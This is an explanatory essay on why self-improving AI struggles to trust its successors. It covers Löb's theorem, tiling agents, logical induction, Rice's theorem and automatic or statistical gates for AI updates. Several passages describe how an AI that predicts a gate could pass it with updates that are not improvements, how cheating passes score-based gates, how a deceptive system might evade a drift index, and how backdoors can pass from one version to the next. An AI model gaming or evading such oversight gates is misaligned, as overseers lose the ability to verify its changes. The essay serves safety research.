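Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of deduction) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A computer can check any proof in T. Since we can encode each proof as a number, we can state claims about T's proofs in T itself, such as "T proves that 2 + 2 = 4".

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if the formal system T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb found a more general result in 1955, while answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem states that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T also proves φ.

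Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T can prove the statement "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. This is surprising because it seems that anyone who trusts T should accept the statement, whether or not the conjecture is true.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the false statement 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

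*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists the four conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. Here □A means "T proves A".

- Self-reference: T can express sentences about their own provability.
- Distribution: if T proves that A implies B, and also proves A, then it proves B.
- Necessitation: whenever T proves A, it also proves □A.
- Introspection: T can prove that necessitation works, so it proves □A → □□A.

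The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Every line is something that T can prove:

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how we chose ψ.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). If T proves ψ, it proves what ψ is equivalent to.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This follows from line 3 by distribution.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is introspection.
6. □ψ → □φ. This combines lines 4 and 5.
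7. □ψ → φ. This combines line 6 with the assumption.
8. ψ. Line 7 is exactly what ψ means.
9. □ψ. This follows from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The argument does not depend on what φ is about, so it applies equally to claims about numbers and claims about what a machine will do.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to an AI that builds successors. An agent tiles if it approves successors with the same design, including the same goal, so that the design can repeat like tiles on a floor. According to the reference article *Tiling Agents*, when all the agents share the same axioms, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that all its conclusions will be true.

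Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that a reactor never overheats. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Its reasoning would have to go like this:

1. The parent may build the successor only if T proves that building it leads to G.
2. The parent can't list the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will be smarter or will know more. It knows only the successor's rule.
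3. From the rule, the parent can prove that for any action *b* the successor takes, T proves "*b* leads to G".
4. It needs to prove something different, that any action *b* the successor takes really does lead to G.
5. To get from line 3 to line 4, it needs "if T proves that *b* leads to G, then *b* leads to G", for every *b* the successor might take.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular *b* only if T already proves that *b* leads to G.

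The parent would therefore have to verify each of the successor's possible actions itself, which is the work it was supposed to hand over. If the designers tried to fix this by giving T a general rule that whatever T proves is true, T would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. It would prove that pumping in coolant keeps the reactor safe and that draining the coolant does too, so the agent would approve anything.

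Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if T is reliable. We may have excellent reasons to believe that everything T proves is true, and we can add that belief to T as an axiom. But the result is a stronger theory that we can use to justify trust in T, but not in the stronger theory itself.

Designers can build a chain of agents in which each uses a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ includes the principle that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent in the chain can't approve any successor that relies on its own proofs in T₀.

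A chain that starts at T₁₀₀ lasts for a hundred generations. The designers could start higher, but MIRI wanted a goal system that survives a billion rewrites, and any chain of this kind ends. Each agent is also mathematically weaker than its parent. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself does not prove. An AI that is supposed to be getting smarter would lose some of its ability to prove things with each rewrite.

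An AI can still make some self-improvements despite this obstacle. For example, if a new routine sorts lists faster and always gives the same answers as the old one, the parent can prove this without trusting any proof it hasn't seen. The obstacle arises when the successor will use its own judgement in situations the parent hasn't examined.

### Two constructions that keep the chain going

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent can avoid the obstacle by technical methods, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. One method uses an endless descending series of theories and a numbered list of all possible texts. The *n*th theory includes the assumption that the next theory is reliable unless text number *n* is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

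Mathematicians don't expect anyone to find a contradiction in ZFC, and a computer can check each text. So every agent can confirm that its own condition holds and approve its successor, and this can go on forever. The series stays consistent because no theory in it can prove that the chain won't stop at some enormous number. A theory that could prove this would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

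This shows that endless approval is possible, but whether an agent trusts its successor shouldn't depend on a question in set theory that has nothing to do with either of them. The theories still get weaker at each step, though they never run out.

Another method, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory, which includes a symbol, κ, for a whole number that the agent doesn't know. Under the theory's rule of trust, if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. The agent acts only if it can prove that the reactor will stay safe for at least κ more steps.

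Suppose building a successor takes one step, and the parent can prove that the reactor is safe during that step. The successor will act only on a proof that the reactor stays safe for κ further steps. By the rule of trust, the parent may conclude that the reactor stays safe for κ − 1 further steps. Adding the first step gives the κ steps that the parent needed to prove, so it approves a successor with exactly the same code and theory.

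The rule avoids Löb's theorem because the trust for each value of κ depends on the value below it, and at zero there is nothing to trust. There is still a descending chain, but it is represented by the symbol κ. The rule is nonetheless useful to the designers, who can see from outside that the theory is right for every value of κ and conclude that the reactor is safe for any number of steps they name. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it would need the general self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids.

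### Too much trust

An agent that trusted its successors completely would have another problem, even if its theory were somehow consistent. Suppose its only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave the job to its next version. It leaves the job only if it can prove that a later version will press the button.

The agent reasons that the next version will either press the button or leave it. The next version will leave it only if it has proved that a later version will press it, and whatever it proves is true. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent needn't press it now. But every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

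This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. Because of it, weakening the obstacle is not always an improvement. An agent must trust its successor enough to hand over work, but not so much that every version can hand over the same work forever.

The theory with κ passes this test. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps. If κ is zero, someone has to press it now, and a promise that a later version will press it doesn't help. The agent doesn't know that κ is above zero, so it can't prove that waiting is good enough, and it presses the button. The reactor example avoids this problem because keeping a reactor safe for zero further steps requires nothing. So the construction lets an agent delegate the avoidance of a disaster indefinitely, but makes it immediately do a job that has no deadline, even if waiting would have been sensible.

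### From proof to probability

Soares and Fallenstein use the term Vingean reflection for the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. It extends Vingean uncertainty to an agent's own successors, since the agent has to trust choices it can't predict. Their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* treats proof-based agents as a simplified setting for studying this.

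In that setting, designers can divide an agent into a suggester, which proposes actions with proofs, and a verifier, which checks the proofs. The suggester can be a huge program that nobody understands, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it or why. Only the simple verifier has to be trustworthy. This works because logic is monotonic, meaning that new information never makes a valid proof invalid.

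Probabilistic evidence can be true and still mislead if someone selects it. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and reports only ten of the tosses, all heads. The report is true, but it is weak evidence about the coin if he chose which tosses to mention. A clever suggester could likewise choose true evidence in favour of a bad successor, and a simple verifier couldn't know what the suggester left out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that separating the suggester from the verifier fails for agents that maximise expected utility, and the 2013 paper offers only a very crude extension to such agents.

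Agents with limited computing power raise a further problem, which the paper states but doesn't solve. They can't search for the best possible successor, because there are too many candidates. If they accept any successor that is good enough, they may end up with a very mediocre one. Schmidhuber's rule is to switch when a change is provably better than searching further. This avoids both problems, but Yudkowsky thought the rule was underspecified.

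Giving up certainty does weaken the obstacle itself. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed this in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They proved that there is a way to assign a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P, such that

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

An agent with these probabilities knows its own opinions as precisely as it likes, but never exactly. This slight uncertainty is just enough to let it handle self-referential sentences without contradiction. For example, suppose a sentence L means "P(L) is below 0.5". If P(L) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and therefore certain of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) therefore has to be exactly 0.5, and the agent remains unsure whether the true value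 is very slightly lower.

The proof shows that such an assignment exists, but not how to compute it. It also doesn't solve the other problem. In *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), Fallenstein argued that an agent using these probabilities can still be certain that somebody will press the button, even though no version of the agent ever does.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found a method that a computer can run. Their method, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.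 If it kept pricing some recognisable kind of claim too low, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying shares in those claims, so the inductor can't make the same mistake for ever.

Among many other results, the paper proves a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor now gives a conjecture a probability of 60 per cent. On the assumption that its own future probability will be above 90 per cent, it should now give the conjecture at least about 90 per cent. In general, for a claim φ and a threshold *p*,

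P(φ, given that the later P(φ) is above *p*) ≥ *p*, approximately.

This is close to what a parent needs, which is the ability to defer to a later self that has thought for longer, without knowing what that self will conclude. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because a sharp one would cause a contradiction with sentences like L.

The guarantee is only that the inductor's trust in itself eventually becomes correct. There is no useful limit on how long that takes, and the inductor may be badly wrong on any given day. An AI that has to approve a successor next week needs a stronger guarantee. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

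The theorem covers beliefs, but a parent AI also has to trust its successor's choices. An AI that makes paperclips may fully trust its later self's estimate of how many paperclips a factory will produce, and still doubt that its later self will aim to make paperclips. To approve the successor, the parent has to expect the successor's choices to serve the parent's current goal well.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has continued to work on tiling for agents of this kind. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines an earlier result, which assumed an agent knows perfectly that its future self will choose the best action, and considers what happens if this knowledge is slightly wrong. If the agent misjudges the value of its future self's choices by at most some amount, such as 0.05, no rewrite can look better than keeping its present design by more than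 that amount. This effect is much milder than the exponential growth that Tětek and colleagues found for agents whose choices are slightly worse than the best, though it concerns one decision rather than a long series.

The result doesn't guarantee that an agent will tile, because it relies on a strong condition. The error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every rewrite the agent might consider, since different rewrites lead the agent to see different things. An agent that compares a million possible rewrites tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, so large errors on a few rewrites can mislead it even if the error is tiny for nearly all of them.

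### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Designers might avoid Löb's theorem by building an agent that fails to meet one of the four conditions its proof needs. Ahrenbach examined this approach using logics of knowledge and belief, in which □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". He showed that the standard systems, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, all meet Löb's conditions once the agent can think about self-referential sentences. The most common logic of knowledge then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

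Ahrenbach removed introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Whatever his agents know is still true, and they never believe a contradiction. One of his two logics replaces introspection with a weaker rule, that an agent believes something only if it can't rule out that it knows it. A stronger rule, that an agent believes it knows everything it believes, would bring back introspection and, with it, Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach also thought a realistic agent should be too cautious to believe that.

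A lack of introspection is quite natural in people, who often know things without having thought about whether they know them, but it suits a theorem-prover much less well. If T proves a sentence, anyone can check the proof by simple arithmetic, so T can also prove that the proof exists. A designer can't remove this introspection from a theory like T without removing arithmetic that the theory needs.

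Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge also face an older argument, the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it. That is what the sentence states, so we have proved it. But these logics include necessitation, the rule that the agent knows everything we can prove, so the agent does know the sentence. This contradiction requires only self-reference, necessitation and the rule that knowledge is true, and Ahrenbach keeps all three.

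This argument doesn't apply to his rules for belief, because beliefs can be false, so those rules look consistent. But for the same reason, they don't let the agent conclude that whatever it believes is true, and the parent needs that step to approve its successor. The part of the system that has enough self-trust to take that step is inconsistent.

Ahrenbach also describes researchers who keep Löb's theorem and use it. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If T proves that both cooperate, then both do, and T can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that both cooperate, and they do. The theorem produces trust here because the proof causes the programs to cooperate, whereas a successor's proof that a reactor is safe does not make it safe.

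Hibbard argued that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by defining AI with finite sets only, which he considered adequate for a finite universe. This helps in principle, because one can establish a fact about a finite system by checking every case, without relying on a general principle that proofs are true. But a chip with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking every case is therefore impractical, and a parent AI that could do it in advance would have little need for a smarter successor.

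### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

Nobody builds AI that acts only on proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems rely on statistical evidence instead of the proofs Schmidhuber required. Several are still named after his Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the result on benchmarks. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how promising a version is from the performance of its descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators alongside its agents. Löb's theorem has no direct bearing on these systems, because none has to prove that its proofs are true.

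Readers made a similar objection as soon as the paper on tiling agents appeared. One said we could equally well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own rules of thumb, and asked why a model based on proofs was any more likely to be relevant than these or countless others. He thought it better to wait until people could see what advanced AI would look like.

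Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in the post that announced the paper. He wrote that its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that the kind of logic it uses is a poor fit for most real environments outside a computer chip. In the discussion that followed, he added that it was neither "obvious nor certain" that work on the Löbian obstacle brought anyone closer to a Friendly AI. In the original post, he defended the work by comparing it to chess. He argued that describing perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but that someone who can't do even that doesn't understand chess well enough to build Deep Blue.

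Soares and Fallenstein support this with a historical example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed what Poe had missed by describing ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Practical chess programs could then approximate that search.

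The comparison shows that an impractical ideal can be useful, but not that this one is. Shannon's tree describes the same game that Deep Blue played. It is much less clear that an agent that acts only on proofs is an ideal version of a trained neural network. Yudkowsky's better argument was that an exact model lets people say precisely what is wrong with it. Once researchers had a logical agent that tiles, they could explain why the same method fails for probabilities. He thought that a list of five important properties his design lacked would by itself justify the effort.

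The strongest reply came from another reader, who argued that the problem arises for any agent that learns, not just for those that rely on proofs or rewrite their code. Learning changes how an agent will act, so when it decides whether to run an experiment, it has to judge whether its later self will use the result well. Designers usually avoid the question by giving the agent a fixed rule, such as treating information as good. A sophisticated agent should instead seek information because it expects to make better decisions with it, and should be able to notice when its way of learning needs a small correction. To do this, it needs some justified trust in its own future reasoning, but Löb's theorem shows that the most obvious account of such trust is inconsistent.

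People manage without a theory of self-trust, but they can't edit their brains very much. If someone whose mind ran on a computer could change any part of it, and made a billion changes relying on ordinary careful thought, he would probably end up with different values or stop working altogether. A sensible person would make far fewer changes. We can therefore learn little from human experience about what a long chain of rewrites requires.

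Designers could also try to avoid the problem by keeping one level of the AI fixed. They would verify the learning algorithm once and never change it, though everything the AI learned could change. Goertzel's steadfast design works roughly like this. The AI would never have to approve a new version of the fixed part. One reader of the 2013 paper suggested an AI whose thinking and decision procedures never change, while its beliefs do. He noticed the weak point himself, which is that the fixed goal makes sense only in terms of beliefs that can change. The AI might also build a separate machine without the fixed part, as Omohundro warned. But a fixed level might be enough for a less ambitious project than an AI that improves itself without limit.

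The Löbian obstacle in its exact form probably arises only because the agents require proof, and logical induction shows how much of it disappears without that requirement. But nobody has a method by which an agent of limited ability can tell, when it has to decide, whether a smarter successor deserves its trust. Real systems accept new versions because they do well on tests, which are poor evidence of what goal a more capable system is pursuing. The best theory of self-trust holds only in the long run.

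### What a full solution would preserve

In the argument about the reactor, G stands for whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The constructions that let the agent approve its successor work just as well if G is that the universe contains as many paperclips as possible. A complete theory of tiling would establish preservation, one of the four claims that make up the Friendly AI requirement. It could also let the designers know before launch that preservation holds, but not whether the goal being preserved is good.

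Agents that approve successors by proof can also pass on errors in their axioms. Suppose one axiom says that the reactor's thermometer is always right. Every agent in the chain can then approve a successor that keeps the reading low by cooling the thermometer, and each approval will be formally correct. An agent that approves only successors with its own axioms has no obvious way to correct a false axiom or adopt a better theory.

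A solution would also help an AI with a bad target. If it could reliably approve its successors, it would no longer have the reason Salib described for holding back.

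## Whether a chain of updates can be checked from outside

An AI that has no good way to judge its successors could leave the decision to a separate program, a gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed update before it takes effect. Many software teams already work this way, accepting a code change only if it passes automatic tests. A gate is sound if it never passes a bad update and complete if it never rejects a good one. As long as nobody replaces the gate, it never has to approve a successor of its own, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But some older theorems limit what any such program can do.

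### What no checker can decide

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on a program's output for each input, such as always outputting an even number. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is more than a thousand lines long, because that depends on the program's text, and you can check it by counting lines.

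To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in a simulation, where M can't touch the valve, and opens the valve once M has stopped. Checking whether the new program ever opens the valve would then determine whether M stops. Since no program can determine that for every M, the checker can't exist.

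In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence. They imagined a containment program that examines what an AI is about to do and stops it if it would harm people. The same proof works with "harm people" in place of "open the valve", so a containment program that was right about every possible AI would solve the halting problem. They concluded that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained.

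Undecidability doesn't by itself make an AI's updates impossible to check, because designers don't have to run every possible program. They can write their AI in a restricted language that they know how to check, and refuse to run anything else. For example, if the language requires the number of times each loop repeats to be set in advance, every program stops and the halting problem doesn't arise. Some questions about infinitely many possible inputs remain undecidable even then, but designers can limit the inputs as well.

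A language model on its own is a restricted program in this sense. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, or piece of a word, and accepts inputs only up to a fixed length. In principle, someone could learn how it responds to every input by trying them all. With 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, that would take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ trials. The obstacle is the number of cases, which is a different problem from the one Rice described. An agent that can write and run new programs, keep notes and use the internet is much closer to the unrestricted programs the theorem covers.

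### A candidate that defeats every gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all possible updates. The gate is a program that reads the code of the old and new programs and always stops with an answer. The proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if the new program scores higher than the old one.

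Suppose the current program scores 0, and someone proposes a candidate that works like this:

1. It runs the gate on the current program and the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. If it accepts, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If it rejects, the candidate scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

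The first step requires the candidate to have access to its own complete code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. A simple example is a program that prints its own text.

Moser and colleagues accept that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a specific candidate, which resembles a practical problem in which an AI that can predict which updates a gate will accept can produce updates that pass the gate instead of better ones. They then prove a similar result for an easier task, in which the gate only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one. No program can always do this either, even if it can read the code of the program that produces the list.

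Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate. A program could then try every possible sequence of tosses and give the more common answer. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and an AI can learn a lot about a hidden gate by observing which updates the gate accepts.

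The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that uses human input, because such a gate isn't a program in the sense the theorem requires. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automatic loop. But this exemption isn't evidence that people would judge the updates any better.

### Which guarantee Friendliness needs

The theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness, and soundness alone could be enough for a Friendly AI. If every accepted update preserves the target, the AI keeps that target no matter how many good updates the gate rejects. The simplest sound gate rejects every update, so it prevents improvement as well as drift.

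A more useful sound gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. The Gödel machine works this way, and Schmidhuber acknowledged in *Goedel Machines* that it ignores any improvement whose usefulness is undecidable. Moser and colleagues show that for their score, a gate like this misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list every real one. This is because some real improvements replace a program that scores 0 because it never stops, and no general method can confirm that a program will never stop.

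Missing infinitely many improvements may be less serious than it seems, since a gate that accepted every second one would also miss infinitely many. The theorem doesn't establish how valuable the missed improvements would be. Missing them would be serious if a less careful project accepted them and got ahead, which was MIRI's worry about checking every rewrite. Refusing an update also isn't always safe, because the update might repair a mistake in the current version.

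The results so far concern whether an update raises a score, but a Friendly AI has to keep its target. The proof assumes that the score depends only on a program's outputs. Having a target depends on more than outputs, since a lookup table can behave identically to a program that searches for its moves, yet only the searching program has a target. So neither Rice's theorem nor the new theorem applies directly to targets.

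A similar argument does apply if we assume that a candidate's target is the target of whichever program it hands control to. Suppose the current AI is friendly, and a candidate runs the gate on its own code. The candidate then hands control to a friendly program if the gate rejects it and to a paperclip maximiser if the gate accepts it. The gate is wrong either way, so no automatic gate that has to judge every possible program can be both sound and complete for keeping a target.

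Some facts about code are easy to check because they don't depend on what the code does. A gate could confirm that the file containing the utility function hasn't changed, and it would be both sound and complete for that property. But the AI might stop using the file, or reinterpret it when its model of the world changes. Designers need a property that a program can check and that also guarantees the AI still pursues the same target. The theorems don't rule out such a property, but nobody has found one for an AI that plans in the real world.

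### Bounded tests and drift

A gate can be reliable if its task is limited enough. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that tests a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time each and skips any that take too long to produce. For example, it might run fifty candidates for up to a minute each. If one of them outperforms the current program within that minute, the gate finds it, and it never picks one that doesn't.

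The candidate that is good if rejected is no longer a problem. It would have to run the whole gate to decide what to output, and that takes longer than a minute because the gate may run each of the fifty candidates for up to a minute. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0. The proofs about gates and bounded tests are also written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

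However, the gate is reliable only about the score within the time limit, and a long series of correct decisions can still make the program worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes two minutes over each, and the gate allows one minute per task. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit, but also makes it fail one that it used to solve slowly:

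| Updates so far | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score, so each one meets the gate's standard for acceptance. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it requires neither a deceptive AI nor self-reference.

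Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit. A two-minute limit would reveal the damage after the first update. This works when the testers know what their usual tests leave out and can sometimes include it. It is harder to apply to an AI's target, because some of the situations that matter arise only once the AI is very powerful.

Current tests are far from sound even for ordinary software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes a study of revisions to a coding agent. The agent's existing tests rejected 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Specially designed tests rejected 59.9 per cent of them, but also 4 per cent of the revisions that left its behaviour the same.

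### Statistical gates

Since proofs are so hard to obtain, some researchers have replaced them with statistical evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that limits the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. The designers choose a total risk δ, such as 5 per cent, and the gate divides it among its tests. One way is to allow test number *k* a risk of

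δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The first test then has a risk allowance of 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.83 per cent, and the tenth about 0.045 per cent. Because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the allowances for the first *K* tests add up to δ × (1 − 1/(*K* + 1)), which is below δ however many tests there are. The risk of failure therefore stays bounded, whereas it would approach certainty if every rewrite carried the same independent risk.

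Later tests need more evidence, but not enormously more. According to the paper, one standard test detects an improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where α is the risk allowed for that test. To have a 90 per cent chance of accepting an improvement of one percentage point, the first test needs about 236,000 comparisons and the billionth about 1.34 million. If there is a limit to how much evidence any one test can provide, though, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. The standard eventually becomes too strict for any update to meet, so endless improvement would require tests that keep growing.

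Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that approximates integrals, running 2,000 chains of 40 proposed updates each. A gate that relied on a quick check with eight problems accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5 per cent of the chains. The statistical gate accepted none, and the final programs solved 77.7 per cent of the problems instead of 75.8, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 per cent risk of error at each test also accepted none, and it needed fewer evaluations than the statistical gate.

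In other simulations, the statistical gate wrongly accepted fewer updates than the simpler gate, but it ended with worse results because it rejected more real improvements. Most of the updates that it avoided wrongly accepting would have done little harm, because they made no difference.

The researchers also tried the gate on an image classifier. It accepted an update that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected another whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on a new sample. The gate can therefore run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong over a long chain. The researchers no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the published evidence didn't meet the required standard.

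Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found Wu and colleagues' stricter method too cautious for language-model agents. They let agents revise their prompts, memory and working methods for 30 rounds, using three sets of tasks and two models. One gate accepted any update that scored higher on its test questions, and 45.6 per cent of those acceptances were mistakes. Luck explains part of this, since an update with no effect will raise the score about half the time. Reusing the same questions leads to more mistakes, because the agent can adapt to them. Of two gates built on Wu and colleagues' method, one accepted no updates and the other accepted only three across all the runs.

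Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of bad updates among those it accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any. It cut the proportion of accepted updates that brought no improvement to 2.8 per cent, and its agents also had the highest final scores on average. But its guarantee was much looser. With the settings they used, it allowed up to 30 per cent of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by ten percentage points or more. Such a limit may be sensible for a search assistant, since people can undo a bad change. But a Friendly AI could lose its target in a single update, so limiting the proportion of bad updates isn't enough.

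Even the stricter guarantee depends on conditions that a self-improving AI may break. The score has to stay the same throughout, the test cases have to represent the situations that matter, and the AI must not be able to alter the gate. Wu and colleagues call the gate and its records a protected layer and accept that their guarantee doesn't cover changes to it.

The survey describes a case without such protection, in which an evaluator developed alongside the skills it was judging. After researchers removed the fixed examples that anchored its standards, one of its measures passed almost every report. Letting an AI improve its own gate therefore requires a way to judge the new gate, which brings back the problem of trusting a successor. If cheating raises the score, it will also pass a statistical gate, because the gate only tests whether the score improved.

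### Measuring drift in a running system

Drift is easier to study if researchers can reduce it to a number. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tried to do this with a language model that revised its answers to 189 tasks, for up to 20 rounds each. The tasks were divided equally between programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. After each round, the system measured how good the answer was, whether it broke any explicit rules, and how far it had moved from the model's first answer.

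A "Goal Drift Index" combined four kinds of change:

- meaning, with a weight of 0.38;
- the statistical distribution of answers, with a weight of 0.29;
- structure, such as length and layout, with a weight of 0.21;
- vocabulary, with a weight of 0.12.

The researchers chose the index's weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using a small set of practice tasks and human judgements of which answers had drifted. The system stopped if the index passed the threshold, if an answer broke all its rules, or if the risk of losing earlier gains became too high.

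On a scale from 0 to 1, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for the programs and from 0.689 to 0.805 for the mathematics. Truthfulness improved much less, from 0.678 to 0.704. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.354 in all three areas. The system recorded no rule violations in programming or mathematics, but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them for making things up.

These results provide little evidence about whether an AI keeps its goals. "Self-improvement" here means that the model revised an answer after the system gave it feedback, not that it rewrote itself. The index also measures changes in answers, which may be unrelated to changes in goals. A new answer with twice as much of every structural feature the index tracks would add 0.21 to the score, nearly half the threshold, even if the model's goal hadn't changed. A model that had acquired a bad goal but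 kept its usual style might score very low.

The averages are low partly because the system stopped when the index went too high. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. Their paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

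The paper's limits on the risk of regression, which it describes as formal guarantees of safety, hold only in a simplified model where the change in quality at each round is independent of the others and normally distributed. In that model, if each round has a 60 per cent chance of improving the answer, the chance of ten improvements in a row is 0.6 per cent. The calculation concerns the quality of answers, and it would be wrong if one change made the next more likely to fail. The researchers warn that the index can't reveal a bad goal present from the start, and that a deceptive system might evade it. The method is better suited to warning people that a system's output has changed than to certifying that its goal has stayed the same.

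### Faults that successors inherit

A fault can also survive a chain of updates because each version builds on the last. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) takes its question from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compromised version of a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. This compiler inserted a hidden flaw into other programs and into new versions of itself, so someone who used it to rebuild the compiler from clean text would still get a compromised one.

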